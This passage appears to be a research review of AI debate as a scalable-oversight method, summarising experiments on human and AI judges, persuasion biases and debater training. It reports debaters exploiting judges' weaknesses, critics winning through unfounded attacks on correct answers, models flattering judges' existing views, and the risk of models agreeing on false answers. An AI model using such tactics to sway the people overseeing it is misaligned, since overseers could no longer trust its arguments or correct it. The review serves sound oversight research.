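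Developers could make this harder by demanding more robust arguments. If Alice had to claim at least 90 of the 99 sub-claims at every split, she would need 41 false ones each time, and the judge would have to be wrong about 41³ = 68,921 leaves, or 7%. But an honest Alice could then defend only claims that truly meet this threshold at every split, and a true claim supported by two thirds of the papers would lose.

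## Experiments on whether judges correct their mistakes

These calculations assume an error rate. We can't work out from theory how often real judges realise they were wrong, so researchers have to measure it.

### Changing minds about supersonic aircraft

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 people in total, on whether judges correct their mistakes. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned these flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the United States funded research and later decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement. About half the participants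 began with a false general belief of this kind.

In the main experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

The judges started below 50%, so they would probably have improved even by guessing again. But guessing would have changed right answers as often as wrong ones. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the false one, so the debates did help. It's less clear how good the judges were by the end, because with only 92 people, their final accuracy of 57.6% is within the margin of error of 50%.

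Most of the gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the supersonic debate, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. This difference could easily be due to chance, so people may have changed their minds only about the debated statement.

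Judges' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of verdicts from people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Developers could therefore discard less confident verdicts, but with a cutoff of 85 they would keep only 28% of all verdicts.

### What an opponent adds

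Carro and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which another 80 people questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned statement, whether it was true or false. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Debate raised confidence by less, from 58 to 68.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on a subject where people had stronger opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, and judges could ask it questions between rounds. They ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

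Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among judges with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptical judges. The paper's summary gives more prominence to debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges. The lead is large for mainstream judges partly because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The 4.7-point lead isn't statistically significant.

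The published percentages also show how often people changed their minds in each direction:

| | Of those who began wrong, ended right | Of those who began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 35% | 11% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |

In both studies, debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy. It did better because far fewer judges gave up a right answer. On COVID-19, this difference was clear only for judges with mainstream views.

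A single adviser is persuasive whether it argues for the right answer or the wrong one. When Rahman and colleagues' consultant disagreed with judges, 75% of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and 51% of those who had been right gave it up. With an opponent present, those rates were 45% and 15%. The opponent therefore seems to have made both true and false arguments less persuasive, with a larger effect on false ones.

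Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that people initially held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they held with high confidence. Confidently wrong judges are more worrying for a supervisor because they have less reason to look for a mistake.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the one Demski's argument requires, though they may seem too low for it. Under his scoring rule, with a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, a debater gains nothing by lying only if the judge accepts more than 56% of valid explanations. In the experiments, nobody checked whether each debate contained a valid explanation of the judge's mistake, and the dishonest side had a chance to answer any explanation that was given.

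Asking judges for their answer only before and after a debate also misses some corrections. If a judge starts with the right answer, believes a lie in the first round, and changes back after hearing the reply, the study records no change of mind, even though Demski's argument depends on this kind of correction. Some of debate's apparent protection may therefore come from corrections that the study didn't measure.

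To find out whether judges correct their mistakes, researchers would have to ask them what they believe after every turn, as Michael and colleagues did after every round. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) collects similar repeated reports from people talking to a single AI, but the propositions are subjective, so its data can't distinguish corrections from mistakes.

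### AI judges with a belief in their instructions

A training run needs far more verdicts than people can give, so developers also want to know whether AI judges correct their mistakes. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models weaker than the debaters. The five commercial models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, scoring between 85% and 93%. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this could be due to chance.

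To study correction, the researchers needed judges who started out wrong, so they wrote either a true or a false general belief into each judge's instructions. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after debate, based on 198 verdicts for each model and belief.

| Judge | With the false belief | With the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% |
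| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% |

With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved, while GPT-5.2 got worse. The changes for the other two models could be due to chance. Even after the most successful correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still wrong four times out of five.

Debate pushed GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief it started with. A developer who looked only at the average across both starting beliefs would miss this, because that average rose just slightly, from 51.5% to 52.5%.

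It is hard to tell how much of this is belief rather than role-play. Each judge had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have understood the debate but stayed in character. The differences between models could then reflect how strictly they play a role. Newer models may also behave differently.

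Consultancy affected Claude Sonnet 4 much as it affected people. The single adviser corrected some of the model's mistakes and caused others. The model's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% with the false belief and fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief.

Rahman and colleagues had better results from role-play. They gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the study's human participants, including their views on COVID-19. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Their final accuracy looks promising, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they corrected.

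### Voting and talking it over

To test juries, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, a gain of 19 points, compared with an average gain of 13 for individual members. Giving more weight to confident members raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

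The researchers formed these groups afterwards from existing data, so nobody actually voted. When most members of a group had started with a false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, up from 19.4%.

In one of the experiments that supplied these verdicts, people went on to talk to each other in online chats of two to four people, for up to ten minutes. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. Discussion raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 but left their accuracy about the same, at 62.2%. When a person instead talked to two AI models, one for each statement, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

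Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 49.0% of the time after debate, but only 44.0% after they had to reach a consensus. The drop came from panels in which two of the three judges had the true belief in their instructions, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that came from a mix of models and had different personas, but in panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Among judges in the minority on the varied panels, 28% of those with the false belief switched to the right answer, while 11% of those with the true belief switched to the wrong one. In the identical panels, the figures were 9% and 17%.

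This supports the idea that a jury needs jurors who make different mistakes. But the varied panels differed in both models and personas, so we can't tell which of these helped. Carro and colleagues also didn't have the varied panels vote, which might have worked at least as well as discussion.

AI judges' confidence mostly reflected the belief in their instructions. Judges with the false belief were less confident when they gave the right answer than when they gave the wrong one. Even so, weighting votes by confidence didn't make panels of Claude Sonnet 4 worse overall. With seven judges, weighted votes were right 62.1% of the time after debate, compared with 56.3% for plain votes. But debate didn't improve the weighted votes, which had been right 63.1% of the time before it. Weighting helped panels in which most judges had the false belief and hurt those in which most had the true one.

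### Jargon, length and speaking order

Judges can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about a detective puzzle, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used rhetoric aimed at a known bias: giving too much weight to early information, overlooking fallacies, trusting technical language, or favouring longer arguments. The side using this rhetoric was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

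Using the rhetoric raised a side's win rate by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If two sides would otherwise each win half the time, a side would win about 59% of debates when it used the rhetoric and about 41% when its opponent did. That difference is enough to make the rhetoric worthwhile for a debater rewarded for winning.

The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, so the study can't show which kinds work.

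Liu and colleagues also kept only the debates in which the rhetoric had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and none away. The average attempt at such rhetoric would therefore probably have a smaller effect than the one they measured. However, training also selects for whatever moves the judge, so the selected debates may be closer to what a trained debater would produce than average attempts are.

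A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches were the same with and without the rhetoric. No opponent pointed out a fallacy or asked what a technical term meant in plain English. Liu and colleagues say that rhetoric can sway judges even when the other side has a chance to respond. That seems too strong, because the other side never responded to the rhetoric. The experiment shows that these techniques can sway people, but not that they would still do so after a good reply.

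There is weak evidence that a reply might help. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other explanations. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might help, but nobody has tested this here, and the people who focused on it may just have been better at detective puzzles.

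Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% of the time when that speaker was wrong, so they were correct only 41% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke second. The study used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so some of this difference could come from the stories themselves.

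Some AI judges have the same weakness. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when it read the true side's argument first and 42% when it read it second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a bias towards the second speaker in debates where that speaker could see the first speaker's argument before replying.

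Developers control the order, so they can deal with this bias without knowing its direction, either by showing each debate in both orders or by choosing the order at random. They can't do the same with jargon or fallacies, because the debaters control those.

### Judges who already trust the AI

In the debate experiments, judges had no particular reason to expect one side to be right. But someone supervising a capable AI may already know its answer, and know that the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban.

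The freelancers first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look into.

The freelancers who received GPT-4's list of questions were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so people would have done just as well by accepting every answer without research. When GPT-4 was wrong, the freelancers' research made them more confident in its answer on average. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, but finding nothing is weak evidence when you don't know the subject well enough to know where to look. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions on GPT-4's lists were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

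This wasn't a test of debate, in which an opponent would have pointed to the mistake. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary experiment that came a little closer. Half of the 192 participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning an older model, GPT-3.5. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

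In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments did better when the model's own answer was wrong. But their probabilities were less accurate overall. They moved less towards the model's answer in general, and there was no clear sign that they were better at telling when to distrust it. Reading both sides may have made them more sceptical of everything the model said, which helps only when the model is wrong.

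Debate is only useful in this situation if it leads to more accurate answers than simply trusting the AI. Achieving this becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a judge who corrects half of its mistakes but rejects 5% of its correct answers lowers accuracy from 95% to about 93%.

### The same judges, after training

These studies provide some evidence that people correct their mistakes after reading a debate, and stronger evidence that an opponent makes it harder for an AI to talk them out of a right answer. The evidence for AI judges is mixed. But all the debaters were off-the-shelf models following instructions, and none had learned from the judges' verdicts.

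In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debaters didn't know what the judge believed. The debates misled 11% of the people who had started out right. As with the ten kinds of lie, this average could be low even if one trick works almost every time, and a debater trained on the verdicts would learn to use that trick. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results are about average arguments rather than the worst ones a debater could find.

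Training might also help the honest debater, who could learn which explanations people understand and how to expose the jargon and fallacies that went unanswered in Liu and colleagues' debates. So we can't assume that judges would correct fewer mistakes after the debaters had been trained.

To find out, researchers would have to train debaters on the verdicts of a group of judges and measure those judges' corrections before and after the training. This would be very expensive with human judges. Training can take many thousands of verdicts, and Carro and colleagues collected 507 from people across all their experiments. AI judges are much cheaper, but a debater trained against one would learn that model's weaknesses. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the same debates in opposite ways, so the results might not apply even to another AI judge, let alone to people.

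## Experiments on whether debate favours true answers

Most experiments on debate report how often the judge ends up right. For training, it matters more whether a debater earns a higher reward by arguing for the true answer than for a false one. The judge's accuracy and the debater's advantage from arguing for the truth can differ a lot, partly because a judge may already know the answer.

### What a debater gains by arguing for the truth

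Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this truth advantage directly. They run each question twice. In one run, an AI argues for the true answer, and p_T is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run, the AI argues for a false answer, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false answer. The agent score difference is

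log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. These probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to one. They do in a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, because both runs then produce the same transcript.

An invented example shows how judge accuracy can mislead. Suppose the 0.8 and 0.6 come from consultancy, and that an AI free to choose its answer argues for the true one 90% of the time. The judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI is truthful and 0.4 when it lies, which averages 0.76. Suppose also that the judge gives the true answer 0.7 after a debate. Judge accuracy is then higher in consultancy, but the agent score difference is about three times as large in debate, at log 0.7 − log 0.3 ≈ 0.85. The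 judge does well in consultancy because the AI is already mostly honest, though consultancy gives it little incentive to stay honest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems. A judge who believed whatever the AI said would therefore be right more than 90% of the time, but the agent score difference would be zero.

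In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged more capable models on 100 of these problems. To avoid infinite logarithms, they used another scoring rule, under which the difference equals 2(p_T − p_F) and ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. But the judge scored 1.24 without any arguments, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with this judge would already do better by telling the truth.

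So most of debate's score came from what the judge already knew. A score of 1.42 means the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 86% on average, compared with 81% when working alone. Consultancy lowered the score by much more than debate raised it. The experiment was small, and the debaters argued for false answers only because the researchers told them to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at the questions with the worst scores, which would help catch a judge like the one in the example of the ten kinds of lie.

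### Arguing for what the model believes

Debate might favour true answers because debaters argue better for things they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tests this on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. The researchers asked four models for their views, repeating and rephrasing each question, and dropped any question that a model answered inconsistently. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view.

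These questions have no established right answers, so the experiment is about honesty rather than truth. A model that sincerely believed something false would presumably have the same advantage. The judge also chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of verdicts, whoever was debating, which suggests it had views of its own. If it shared the debaters' views, they would have won more often when defending those views, even if their arguments were no better.

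When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it rated the arguments they made against their own views as clearer and more relevant. When the models could choose a side and learned that the judge probably disagreed with them, they often defended the judge's likely view instead of their own. This is a bad sign for debates in which the debaters choose their opening answers, because a debater may do best by telling the judge what the judge already thinks.

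### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Many of the early successes came from debates about a text hidden from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, describes the usual set-up. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge hasn't, but can see quotations that the debaters choose and the system verifies. One debater defends the right answer to a question about the story and the other defends a wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

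Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found the same for AI debaters. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, although this trend was unclear for the strongest models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found similar results for reading comprehension but more mixed ones for tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. That makes sense, because when the judge can't see the story, the honest debater can help simply by quoting the relevant passage.

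Unlike these studies, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters on the judge's verdicts. The debater was a small Llama model, trained to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points over the course of training. Training the model to persuade the judge without an opponent didn't improve accuracy.

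After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant mostly repeated its earlier quotations. Debaters that did better with the judge used in training also did better with a different judge (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on the original judge.

However, the debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading a case for each answer by consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-round debates. At least in this experiment, then, what helped judges find the true answer was mostly seeing the evidence for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned the debaters their answers,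 so the result doesn't show whether a debater would learn to choose the true one.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

Newer experiments let the model give its own answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to argue for an answer it judges to be wrong, so the comparison between debate and consultancy is fairer than usual.

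The table shows how much better the judges did with debate than with consultancy, in percentage points of F1 averaged over right and wrong solutions. It also gives the researchers' estimates of how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
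| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the changes in the last two aren't. The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy.

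*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a debate that worked. The problem was to build a tree (a branching diagram that starts from a single root) with n points and a given total s. To get the total, you count the points at or below each point, then add up these counts. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached by attaching every other point directly to the root. The proposer's program, however, rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n.

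Without a critic, the judge tried the examples that came with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case where the program would fail. With three points and a total of three, the program would go ahead, although the smallest possible total is five. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, traced the example and rejected the program.

In a debate that failed, the honest critic correctly explained that another program gave the wrong output when n was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case. The code contained no such case, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

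The paper attributes the difference between the pairs to the two conditions mentioned earlier, that the critic is more accurate than the unaided judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this ability isn't enough by itself. The critics in the two pairs that didn't benefit were about as accurate as their judges, so the judges had little to learn from them.

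This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions held for three pairs and failed for the other two, so we can't tell which matters more. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the difference. Elasky and colleagues say in their own summary that debate helps once the judge's ability passes some threshold.

When debate did help, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. This is encouraging for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

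For the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. So one good criticism was usually enough, without the long chains of replies that theorists worry about. But the debaters hadn't been trained to mislead the judge, so the critics had little need to reply again.

Elasky and colleagues also found that in pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on new olympiad problems. Exposing a bad step therefore doesn't show that the answer is wrong. If the judge has to rule only on the final answer, a valid objection can lead to the wrong verdict.

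### Agreeing instead of arguing

If judges struggle to settle arguments, the AI systems could try to settle them instead. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions where two models had given different answers and exactly one was right. The models looked for the specific point on which they disagreed and discussed it for up to five rounds. Either could adopt the other's answer at any time. In the comparison debates, each model had to keep defending its original answer.

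Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0% after reading the two models' separate arguments, and 49.2% after debate. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time, so debate gave the judges no useful help in choosing.

After collaboration, however, the judge had little to decide, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted what they had agreed on. The 62.1% figure therefore mostly measures how often the model that was right persuaded the one that was wrong. A judge who always sided with the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, although a real supervisor might not know which model was stronger.

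Collaboration also lost its advantage over debate when the judge was more capable. For one pair of models, collaboration scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points lower with stronger ones. This fits the finding that debate helps when the judge can check what a critic says.

Jiang and colleagues didn't train the models, and they assume that the models are cooperative and generally follow instructions. This is a much stronger assumption than debate needs. If developers rewarded models for reaching an answer that the judge accepted, the models could agree on a false answer, and none of them would have an incentive to object. Collaboration seems useful for improving the answers of models that are already honest, but it gives a dishonest model no incentive to become honest.

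### Choosing whatever the judge likes best

Training debaters takes a lot of compute, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used a less compute-intensive substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The researchers generate many solutions to a problem and select the ones the judge rates most highly. Picking the best of 20 exploits the judge's weaknesses more than picking the best of two, much as longer training does. The researchers can also select the critiques that most lower the judge's rating of a solution.

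In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated 28 programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles before a weaker judge. Without a critic, selecting the highest-rated solutions made the answers to the programming problems less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, so solutions that did better with the judge were more likely to be right.

A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on proofs. Giving the proposer the same amount of extra thinking helped less on programming problems and puzzles, so the benefit there didn't come just from writing more text. On proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate did.

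Surprisingly, selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. If this is right, developers need a critic but don't need to train it, and the contest between two improving debaters, which is central to the theory, adds little. But the experiment used too few questions to detect a small benefit. The critics also had no private space to think, so they often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of them. And the proposers may not have been under enough pressure to learn to get past an ordinary critic.

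Full training gives some reason to think they would learn this eventually. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues trained a model against critics that didn't improve during training, and it did no better than a model trained without a critic. They conclude that the model and the critic have to learn together.

### Training with a judge that makes mistakes

The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether true answers keep their advantage as debaters improve. Alice chooses her own answer to each mathematics problem. The researchers know the right answers but don't use them for training, so they can check whether the judge's mistakes lead her to choose wrong answers.

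Without a critic, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% before the decline described earlier. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. When the researchers directly rewarded Alice for right answers, she reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

Two percentage points isn't much, and the comparison used only three runs without a critic and four with one. It seems more important that Alice's accuracy didn't fall afterwards. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

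The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. They compared training with Alice's solution alone, with Bob's critique added, and with both Bob's critique and Alice's rebuttal added.

| Judge | What the judge reads | Accuracy of Alice's answers | Reliability of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Solution | Peaks at 72.6%, then falls | Falls steadily |
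| Standard | Solution and critique | Peaks at 74.7% and stays near that level | Holds up much longer |
| Weakened | Solution | Worst of the three weakened versions | Falls fastest |
| Weakened | Solution and critique | Better than with the solution alone | Much worse than for the standard judge |
| Weakened | Solution, critique and rebuttal | Almost as high as with the standard judge and a critique | Starts lower and still declines |

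With the weakened judge, a rebuttal recovered most of the accuracy Alice had lost. It gave no advantage with the standard judge, which fits the finding that one good criticism is enough for a judge who can check it. A weaker judge is more likely to believe a false criticism, so Alice needs a chance to answer it.

The weakened judge became less reliable during training even with a rebuttal, and the arguments were disappointing. Bob often made false accusations, and Alice replied with more aggressive rhetoric. Alice's answers were better, but neither debater had learned to argue honestly, so the result fell short of an honest equilibrium.

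A model can learn to give true answers even while its judge is getting worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which this effect was more pronounced. It used a different model, a weaker judge and easier mathematics problems. The proposer's answers became more accurate during training, while the critic increasingly misled the judge with unfounded criticism.

In an invented example, the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the proposer is right 80% of the time, the judge's verdicts are correct only 35% of the time (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 95%). Yet the proposer is four times as likely to win with a right answer as with a wrong one, so training still rewards accuracy.

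This may be enough for developers who only want the proposer's answers. But the critic in this example learns that it can win most debates by attacking right answers. If the critic improved further, the proposer's advantage from being right could disappear, because a judge who rejects every answer gives the proposer no reason to prefer true ones. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, limits of up to 150 words on critiques prevented this outcome but may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors.

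The experiment also suggests why systematic errors are so damaging. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematical ability did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have similar weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn to exploit a judge from fairly few problems and then do so on any problem.

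Rewards were stronger than instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, but during training she gradually learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly. Her peak accuracy was similar to that of a model without the instruction. This is encouraging, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction to mislead is much easier to overcome than a goal a model has learned for itself. Training also overrode good instructions. Bob learned to pick at trivial flaws whether the researchers told him to be honest or to make the strongest case against Alice, because both versions of Bob earned rewards only when Alice lost.

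In a separate test, the researchers gave Bob rewards based on the right answers, and he quickly learned to tell whether Alice's solutions were correct. When they instead rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.
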